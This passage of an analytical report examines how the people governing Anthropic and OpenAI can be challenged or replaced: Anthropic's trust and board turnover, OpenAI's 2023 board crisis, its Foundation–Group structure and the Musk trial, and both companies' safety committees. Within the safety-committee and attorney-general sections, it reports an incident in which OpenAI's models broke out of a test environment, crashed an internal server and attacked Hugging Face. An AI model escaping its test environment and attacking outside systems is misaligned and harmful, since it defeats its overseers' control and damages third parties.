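Outsiders may be able to take trustees to court. According to the law forum post, the agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, enforce the trust's terms. A court could stop trustees from breaking those terms, and judges can generally remove a trustee for serious misconduct. But the stockholders who sued would not get to choose the successor, and trustees who had only made unpopular choices would face little legal risk.

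### What it takes to change or end the trust

Anthropic designed the trust from the start so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained seats on the board.

Before November 2025, one route required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock, according to a Longterm Wiki entry. Another required majorities among the founders' shares and the preferred stock. Older reports put the first threshold at 85% from November 2025 onward. Shareholders with more than 15% of the eligible votes could then protect the trust even if all the others opposed it.

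*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected early on that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, since they could apparently overrule or abolish it and the details were unpublished. The charter that loops read in October 2026 only partly answered this objection. It required the trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of several share classes, to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, but the private agreement could still contain an override.

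The figure of 85% should not be carried over to the listed company. It comes from an arrangement in which preferred stock counted towards the threshold, and preferred stock normally becomes common stock when a company lists. The Class F share would also change the meaning of any percentage. If an 85% threshold applied to the general vote, for example, the founders would need this share of the Class A votes to reach it:

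(85 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 = 70%

Without the founders, no coalition of other shareholders could reach even 50%.

Mowshowitz reads the public prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Employees can vote their Class E shares only on certain protected matters. If Mowshowitz is right, overruling the trust may no longer require outside investors' support. His summary does not specify what majority the two groups need.

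According to the same prospectus, the trust could lose its share. The Standard reported that Anthropic's stated aim was to keep some flexibility in case circumstances changed, and that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

The trust's power would probably be more secure after the founders leave. The Class E shares expire with the Class F share, so founders and employees would presumably lose their joint power to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Unless another override remains, the trustees would then control a majority of the board and choose their own successors, and nobody else could replace them.

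### Who has left, and why

Nine people have served as trustees since 2023, and five of them have left. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson were still trustees in October 2025, according to Wikiwand, a copy of Wikipedia. Lichtenberg's list of the four trustees a year later includes neither of them.

| Trustee | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | 2023 | Still serving | |
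| Jason Matheny | 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with policy work at RAND, the research organisation he leads |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | April 2024 | To join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Between October 2025 and October 2026 | None found |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | Between October 2025 and October 2026 | None found |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Still serving | |
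| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | By October 2026 | None found |
| Ben Bernanke | June 2026 (announced in July) | Still serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Still serving | |

When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, Shah said that the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition and that Cuéllar's background in law and international affairs would be invaluable. Cuéllar left within about nine months.

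The board has been more stable. Eight people have been directors since the trust began, and two have left.

| Director | Who chose them before the listing | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | Before 2023 | Still serving | |
| Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | Before 2023 | Still serving | |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Not the trust | Before 2023 | May 2024 | To focus on his work at the funder Open Philanthropy |
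| Yasmin Razavi | Voting preferred shareholders | 2023 | Serving in October 2026 | |
| Jay Kreps | The trust | May 2024 | May 2026 | None found |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | May 2025 | Still serving | |
| Chris Liddell | The trust | February 2026 | Still serving | |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | April 2026 | Still serving | |

Turnover can be expressed as a yearly rate:

turnover = departures ÷ (seats × years)

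The trust has had five seats for about 3.2 years, which is about 16 seat-years, so its rate is 5 ÷ 16, or 31% a year. The board started with five seats and now has seven. If it grew in February 2026, when Liddell became its sixth member, it has had about 17.6 seat-years and its rate is 11% a year.

None of the seven departures is known to have followed a contest. The stated reasons for three of them were other work or a conflict of interest, and the other four are unexplained. If the stated reasons are true, between zero and four of the seven departures were forced, which is too wide a range to support any conclusion. As a listed company, Anthropic must now report directors' resignations, but not trustees'.

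After Christiano left, three trustees ran the trust for over a year, so two of them may have been enough to make its decisions. The trustees were slow to use their right to choose directors. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, notes that the trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026.

That majority ended when Kreps resigned the following month. The trust had elected three of the six remaining directors. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted him and his allies. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat, but it was still empty in early October.

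Four of the six directors then serving were co-opted, according to the measure devised by Coles and colleagues. But the trust had chosen three of those four and investors had chosen the other. Dario Amodei's influence over the trust's choices depends on how closely the trustees consult the company. The trust itself is a clearer case of co-option, because trustees already in office elected three of its four current members and the company selected the fourth.

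### The five measures applied

No one has contested the three board seats outside the trust's control, but Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company, so this isn't evidence of whether public shareholders would. The larger gaps in the public record concern the trust, whose agreement is private.

| Measure | Trustees | Four directors elected by the trust | Other three directors |
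| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may nominate | Sitting trustees, in consultation with the company | The trust | The board and, under Delaware's default rules, shareholders |
| Who decides | Sitting trustees | The trust | Founder LLC, or Class A holders if the founders have no majority |
| Smallest group able to replace a majority | Unknown during a term; probably three trustees when terms end | Probably three trustees | Four founders |
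| Contests observed | None known | None known | None since the listing |
| How departures came about | Two with a stated reason, three unexplained | One, unexplained | One, to focus on other work |

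## Who can replace the people who govern OpenAI, and what did the 2023 fight show?

The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints every director of OpenAI Group, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. At Anthropic, by contrast, the trustees who choose most of the directors are not directors themselves.

Within five days in November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced out three of the four directors who opposed them, even though employees had no vote on who sat on the board.

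### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit then controlled the whole company through a six-member board. Three members were executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Investors were entitled to a share of the profits but had no influence over the board (Fortune, 2023).

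Only OpenAI's directors could elect a director or remove one, with or without a reason. The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, gave this power to the nonprofit's members and made the directors its only members. A majority of them could also act by signing a document, without holding a meeting or warning the others. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were a majority of the remaining six. A board of nine would have needed five.

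On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and took him off the board. The company announced that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in Fan and Nguyen's law review article. Brockman did not know about the meeting. According to Fortune (2023), his fellow directors removed him from the board shortly afterwards, and he quit the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and tried to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.

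On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Employees then published a letter saying they might follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and Sutskever himself. Many also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

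The board gave way late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

The bylaws still mattered, because only sitting directors could elect new ones. The employees could not install a board themselves, so they needed the agreement of the directors they wanted to remove. This probably helps explain why the result was a compromise. One of the four directors who had dismissed Altman kept his seat, and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, when Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo also joined, according to NTD.

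Standard measures of contests would leave out nearly all of this. No seat ever had more than one candidate, so the share of seats contested was zero. But five of the six directors lost their seats within a week, two because colleagues removed them and three under pressure from staff, so the forced share of departures was 100%.

### Why the board lost

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, so a lack of authority doesn't explain its defeat. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is an especially important part of a nonprofit board's job, Piedmont Exedra reported.

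One possible reason employees did not side with the board is that the directors never properly explained why they dismissed Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that the company told staff the dismissal was a response to a "breakdown in communications", not to malfeasance or the company's safety practices.

The Musk case, which went to trial in 2026, showed how much more the directors could have said in 2023. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In a 2025 deposition, he described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors. Toner told the jury that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Murati said in video testimony that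 Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

Publishing this in 2023 might have won over some employees. But withholding it can't be the whole explanation, because Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone and still signed the letter calling for his return.

Their signatures are also evidence against personal loyalty to Altman being the deciding factor, at least for the most senior people. Loyalty probably mattered to others, since three senior researchers resigned on the first night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job.

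The share sale gave employees an obvious financial motive, but it is hard to tell how much it mattered. Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, so the prospect of a large loss did not stop him. He changed sides once the company looked likely to collapse. He said he wanted to save OpenAI, but a wish to save his shares would explain the change equally well. Comparing employees who owned a lot of stock with recent hires who owned little would reveal little, because more than 90% of the staff signed and the two groups would look almost the same even if money was the main motive for many of them.

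A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026) attributes the board's defeat to pressure from Microsoft. Microsoft had no vote, and OpenAI's investors got no warning of the dismissal. Microsoft's power came from being one of the few companies where OpenAI's staff could have continued their work together, because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. Without Microsoft's offer to hire them, employees who resigned would have risked both their jobs and the value of their shares. The offer made their threat to leave believable, but it does not explain why they wanted Altman back, since the first resignations and Murati's efforts to rehire him came before it.

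These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much loyalty mattered compared with money. It is clearer that the employees had power because the directors could appoint any chief executive they liked but could not keep the company running if nearly everyone left. Some trial witnesses blamed bad legal advice to the board, while experts cited by Atkins (2026) in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

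Such a revolt is a poor substitute for a right to vote. This one needed nearly all employees to agree and another employer rich enough to hire them, and it reinstated a chief executive whom the board had just tried to discipline. Employees would probably have found it much harder to organise a revolt to remove directors against the chief executive's wishes.

### The Foundation's power over the Group board

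Since the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the business, OpenAI Group, through a special class of stock, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI, confirms that the Foundation's board alone can appoint the Group's directors and that it can also remove them. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue any other stock that carries a vote on directors, except for certain Class B shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N stock.

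Other shareholders have limited power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Group's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, the others need this fraction of their combined votes:

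66.7 ÷ (100 − 26) = 90%

Investors could not remove OpenAI Group directors without Microsoft, because the others hold only 47% between them. If they succeeded, they could remove three of the nine directors in a year, but the Foundation could fill all three seats with people of the same views. Investors therefore cannot choose the board. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they could still use the power to remove directors to punish those who put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors.

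The Foundation's appointing power also protects the company against takeovers, because someone who bought every ordinary share in the Group today could not appoint any directors. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile bid from Musk.

Since October 2025, dismissing the chief executive has required the votes of two thirds of the Group's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by Schizer summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Altman is the only employee on the nine-member board, so six of the other eight directors would have to vote against him, and any three could block the dismissal.

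The new rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors at the time, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, voted to dismiss him. He is safer now because anyone trying to remove him would have to persuade more non-employee directors, and because all but one of them joined after the old board lost the 2023 fight.

The Foundation could also get around the rule by replacing any Group directors who refused to dismiss the chief executive. If its board decides by simple majority, that would take the votes of six of its eleven members.

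### Who chooses the Foundation's directors

Under the 2017 bylaws, only the nonprofit's sitting directors vote in its annual board elections. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* traces this power to bylaws from January 2016. The earliest tax filings list three directors, Altman, Musk and an employee, Chris Clark, and it is unclear how they got their seats. They and their successors could choose all later directors.

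OpenAI must have amended its bylaws since 2017, because that year's version allows at most seven directors and the Foundation now has eleven. The current version doesn't seem to be public. If the main rule is unchanged, six of the eleven directors could elect, drop or dismiss any of the others, and nobody else could nominate or vote for a candidate.

Nine of the Foundation board's eleven directors joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019, so its co-opted share is 0.82. Apart from Altman, D'Angelo is the only current director who served before then. On the Group's board, the co-opted share is 7/9, or 0.78. These figures count Taylor as co-opted, although he joined as part of a settlement with directors who had just dismissed Altman.

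### How far the two boards overlap

Throughout 2026, every director of the Group has also been a director of the Foundation. A simple fraction therefore captures the overlap:

overlap = directors on both boards ÷ Foundation directors

| Date | Foundation directors | Group directors | On both boards | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before July 2026 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 88% |
| After Vélez and Vince joined, July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 90% |
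| After Christiano joined, September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 82% |

The OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both its own board and the Group's, which slightly increased the overlap between the two. Paul Christiano's appointment reduced it because Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, is a director only at the Foundation and a non-voting observer at the Group. The only other director who sits just on the Foundation's board is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

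To replace the Group's board, Christiano and Kolter would need the votes of at least four of the nine directors who sit on both that board and the Foundation's. Those four would have to vote to remove close colleagues or themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep its mission and commercial success together and to "avoid fragmented governance". Not For Private Gain objects that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's power to dismiss them is of little use.

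Some later evidence supports that worry. An update from Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. It also quotes Taylor, who chairs both boards, telling the court in the Musk case that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" while the Group "ensures safety". That description is odd, because the Foundation appoints the Group's entire board. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and may not have meant to describe the Foundation's powers in full.

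The attorneys general of Delaware and California limited the overlap between the two boards when they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, must not sit on the Group's board. The deadline was 28 October 2026, and Christiano's appointment on 9 September met it.

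California's wording leaves a little room to dispute whether OpenAI complied. It calls for at least one "current" Foundation director, in addition to the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to that role, which suggests that someone already on both boards would give up a Group seat. Instead, OpenAI added a new person, and no one gave up a seat. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which is critical of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

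### What the attorneys general can demand

Outsiders can't vote on the Foundation's directors, so the strongest outside check on them is the state. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that, under state law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in California.

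The two attorneys general had the most leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed them not to object. Under OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, the nonprofit would have had no more power than any other minority shareholder, and investors would have elected the Group's directors, as at an ordinary company. OpenAI dropped that plan after the attorneys general intervened. Their intervention protected the nonprofit's mission, but it also made the Group's board seats less contestable.

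The agreement with California gives its attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to:

- a change of control of the Group
- a change to the Group's mission
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduces its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice does not count until it contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. Senior Group staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. But the agreement does not require OpenAI to give notice of who is joining or leaving either board.

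An attorney general who is notified of a transaction can't veto it and has to persuade a judge to stop it. Not For Private Gain argues that both attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed Group directors who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them. Courts can sometimes remove a charity's directors for serious misconduct. But the agreement with California gives the attorney general no power to dismiss anyone, and neither state can choose a successor.

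California has since sued OpenAI, but press reports don't mention any request to remove anyone. The case, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing both the Foundation and the Group and wants court orders, repayment of any improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

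California's claims against OpenAI rest on consumer protection and public nuisance law, which apply to businesses generally, not on the directors' duties to a charity. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If California wins, a judge could change how OpenAI tests its models without removing any of its eleven directors.

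### Musk's attempt to remove Altman through the courts

Musk was one of OpenAI's first directors, and while he was on the board he could vote on who held the other seats. Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) reports that he left in 2018 after his co-founders declined to give him control. After that, he could challenge the leadership only by buying the company or suing it.

Elon Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman had accepted about $38 million from him for a charity and then turned it into a business. He demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*). OpenAI objected that, only weeks before the trial, he had changed his demands to include Altman's removal as chief executive (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*).

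In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Thubron (2026) in *Elon Musk loses OpenAI trial after jury says he waited too long*. The jurors only had to decide whether Musk had known enough about OpenAI's shift towards profit more than three years before he sued. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, though lawyers told Gulf News that appeals courts rarely overturn such findings.

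The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission and whether a donor can get a charity's leaders removed. It showed that private challengers need to act quickly. Under the same three-year limit, a claim about the October 2025 restructuring would expire around October 2028.

Few people could bring such a lawsuit, however. The law usually leaves attorneys general to enforce a charity's purposes, and Musk's case relied on his own large donations. Even if he had won, he could not have chosen Altman's successor or put himself back on the board.

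The trial did harm the incumbents' reputations, as a proxy contest can. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that Altman had "hardly emerged unscathed" after witnesses called him dishonest. He remains on both boards, although *OpenAI Report Card* reports that a congressional committee is investigating his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, and that ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into them.

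### The five measures applied

Only two directors are known to have left the board since Altman returned to it. Simo took an executive job at OpenAI, and Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Public embarrassment contributed to Summers's exit, but no rival was seeking his seat.

| Measure | OpenAI Foundation board | OpenAI Group board |
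| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may nominate | Sitting directors, under the 2017 bylaws; current bylaws unpublished | The Foundation |
| Who decides | Sitting directors | The Foundation; a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors |
| Smallest group able to replace a majority | Probably six of the 11 directors | Probably the same six people |
| Contests observed | No rival candidates known; staff forced a change of majority in 2023 | None known |
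| How departures came about | In 2023, colleagues removed two and staff pressure forced out three; since then, one new job and one resignation after a scandal | The same two departures since 2023, at least one of them after the Group took its present form |

### What a share listing would change

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for a listing, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links the appointments of Vélez and Vince to those plans. Under the present rules, people who bought the shares could not elect anyone to the board.

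The Foundation's power comes from its Class N stock, not its 26% stake. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board. It has 100% of the votes on appointing directors, so the gap between its votes and its capital is 74 percentage points, and would be 100 if it sold the stake. Mark Zuckerberg's gap at Meta is 47 points.

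The Foundation would lose some protection by selling its stake, though. While it holds 26%, it needs support from holders of only about another 7% to stop shareholders from removing a director. Without the stake, it would need a third of the votes from other shareholders. Removal would still be difficult at a listed company if the threshold is two thirds of all votes, because many small shareholders never vote.

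OpenAI could also rewrite the rules before it lists, as Anthropic did when it added the founders' share. The Foundation would have to consent to losing its power to appoint directors, and California would get 21 days' notice. But nine of the eleven people making the Foundation's decision would be Group directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the SEC to delay the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its structure.

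If OpenAI Group went public, it would probably count as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, because the Foundation alone elects its directors. Anthropic has used that status to put an executive on its nominating committee. OpenAI has promised California that only independent directors will sit on the Group's nominating committee, though the Group's board decides which directors count as independent. OpenAI cannot end that agreement without the state's consent.

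## Can anyone challenge the members of a safety committee?

A board appoints the members of its own committees, so anyone who wants a seat on a safety committee has to join the board first and then win the support of most directors. A majority of the board can usually also remove a committee member without removing them as a director. The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Anthropic's own board appoints its safety and risk committee.

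### How OpenAI's committee changed

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, less than ten days after dissolving the team that worked on the long-term risks of AI. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) lists four directors among the committee's members: Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The other five members were senior employees. Two were the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight (Carrier Management, 2024). The other three, Aleksander Mądry, Lilian Weng and John Schulman, led teams working on safety and alignment. Six of the nine members, including Altman, worked for the company whose safety they were overseeing.

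OpenAI gave this first committee 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board, but the committee could not stop anything by itself.

One of its recommendations was to make the committee independent, ThePrint's *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body* reported that September. Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and the retired US general Paul Nakasone joined them, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left, so seven of the nine original members had gone within four months without anyone running against them.

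In *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato di sicurezza “indipendente”*, HTML.it questioned how independent OpenAI's new safety committee was, since all its members were still directors of the company. By contrast, nobody on Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on some of Meta's decisions about users' posts, is a Meta director.

Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. His appointment shows that a critic can get a seat on the committee, but he got his because the incumbents invited him.

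### What the committee can stop

In 2024, the SSC shared its power to delay releases with the full board. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* explains that company leaders would brief the SSC on safety tests, and that the committee could delay a launch "alongside the full board". By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay releases as the committee's own.

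OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware later that year strengthened the committee. The SSC can now require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal is meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

It is less certain how far the power extends. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee has a contractual right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It is unclear, for instance, whether OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon counted as a safety and security matter that the committee could review. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, did not clarify this, because the version current in September 2026 dated from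 April 2025, before the agreements.

The best available evidence of how the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which also delayed releases, and that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

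### A committee without known staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the announced hires work on grants and general operations. The Group must provide the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge, but the contract that sets out this support is private.

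The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on the people it supervises to tell it what is going wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI's security responders traced suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI paused the tests after the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, then resumed them three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

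Employees can also go to the committee directly. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, two of whom had worked on that investigation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported alarm among campaigners and quoted one accusing Altman of firing "the very people hired to keep us safe".

Korbak, Wang and Balesni took their case to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms at the time. They warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. If they are right, the committee, which lacks formal sources of information, has also lost some of its informal ones.

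Korbak and his co-signatories asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside safety auditors access like that of employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four auditing organisations. But Altman had promised this access before the dismissals, so the agreements are not evidence that the letter worked or that the committee intervened. The three did not ask for any committee member to be replaced, and they had no vote on who sits on the committee.

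### Who could remove the committee's members

If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the SSC, it has five members. The other six of the Foundation's eleven directors are Altman, Taylor, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Six votes are probably enough to replace the committee's members, so these directors could do it without the vote of anyone on the committee. All six would have to agree, so Altman could block the change by siding with the committee.

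All six are also directors of OpenAI Group, as are three of the committee's five members. Most of the people who can halt a release therefore also have duties to the company making it. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer.

The attorneys general protected the position of committee chair more than the person who holds it. The chair must not sit on the Group's board, so only Kolter and Christiano currently qualify. If the board removed Kolter as chair, it would have to promote Christiano, appoint a new director, or ask someone to give up a Group seat. The Delaware Department of Justice must also receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", though it is unclear whether replacing a committee chair would count.

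### What the use of a power shows

The two formal delays are evidence that the SSC has real authority over releases, but weak evidence that its members are secure. Suppose that every formal delay has the same probability p of costing the members their seats. The chance that two delays pass without consequences is (1 − p)². The same 95% test as for empty election records sets the upper limit for p:

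(1 − p)² = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − √0.05 = 78%

Two delays without a reprisal therefore rule out very little. The committee may also have asked for delays only when it expected company leaders to agree, or when waiting would do them little harm. Kolter's statement that nobody pushed back is consistent with either possibility. A better test would be a long delay to an important model, against Altman's wishes, shortly before a share listing.

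In November 2023, three of the four OpenAI directors who had dismissed Altman lost their own seats. Until then, an observer could easily have assumed that the directors' legal authority made their positions secure.

The delays don't show contestability either, because no outsider could have taken the seat of a member who delayed a model too readily or failed to delay a dangerous one.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

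In October 2026 Anthropic's committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. Neither is a company executive, and the trust chose both as directors.

Members of Anthropic's safety committee could lose their seats if four of the seven directors reassigned them or if the trustees removed them from the board. Nominating committees often recommend who should sit on a board's other committees. If Anthropic's does, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has a say in who supervises its safety.

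Both members have experience in large institutions rather than AI research. Narasimhan runs a drug company, and Liddell has been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a deputy chief of staff at the White House. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that description would also fit the committee it has indirectly produced. OpenAI's committee has two machine learning researchers, Kolter and Christiano, who are better able to question technical evidence.

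It is unclear whether Anthropic's committee has its own staff or can stop a release. Under Delaware law, a board committee has only the powers that the board or the company's founding documents give it, so a hostile board majority could generally narrow the committee's powers instead of replacing its members. The committee also has only two members, so a majority decision requires both to agree.

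### Panels of employees

Many of the bodies that make day-to-day AI safety decisions consist of employees. The chief executive cannot dismiss a director but can generally dismiss an employee or close the panel the employee sits on.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Company leaders then make the decision, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI has closed several other internal groups (The Indian Express, *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team*), but its agreements with the attorneys general require it to keep the SSC.

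Anthropic has given a similar role to one person, Jared Kaplan, who became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 and applies the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Kaplan is also one of the seven founders who control the general shareholder vote, so he is much harder to overrule than an ordinary employee.

Alphabet's shareholders have no vote on who sits on the two internal councils that Google DeepMind described in 2025. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its head of responsibility, Helen King, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led a second council on the risks of artificial general intelligence. In 2024 some shareholders proposed adding AI to the formal duties of the audit and compliance committee of Alphabet's board. The proposal failed, and it would not have changed who sat on the committee.

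At Microsoft, the board's Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee oversees the company's responsible AI work, among many other subjects, and executives lead an internal Responsible AI Council. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves decisions about risky models to senior company leaders. xAI's risk management framework (2025) makes individual employees responsible for particular risks.

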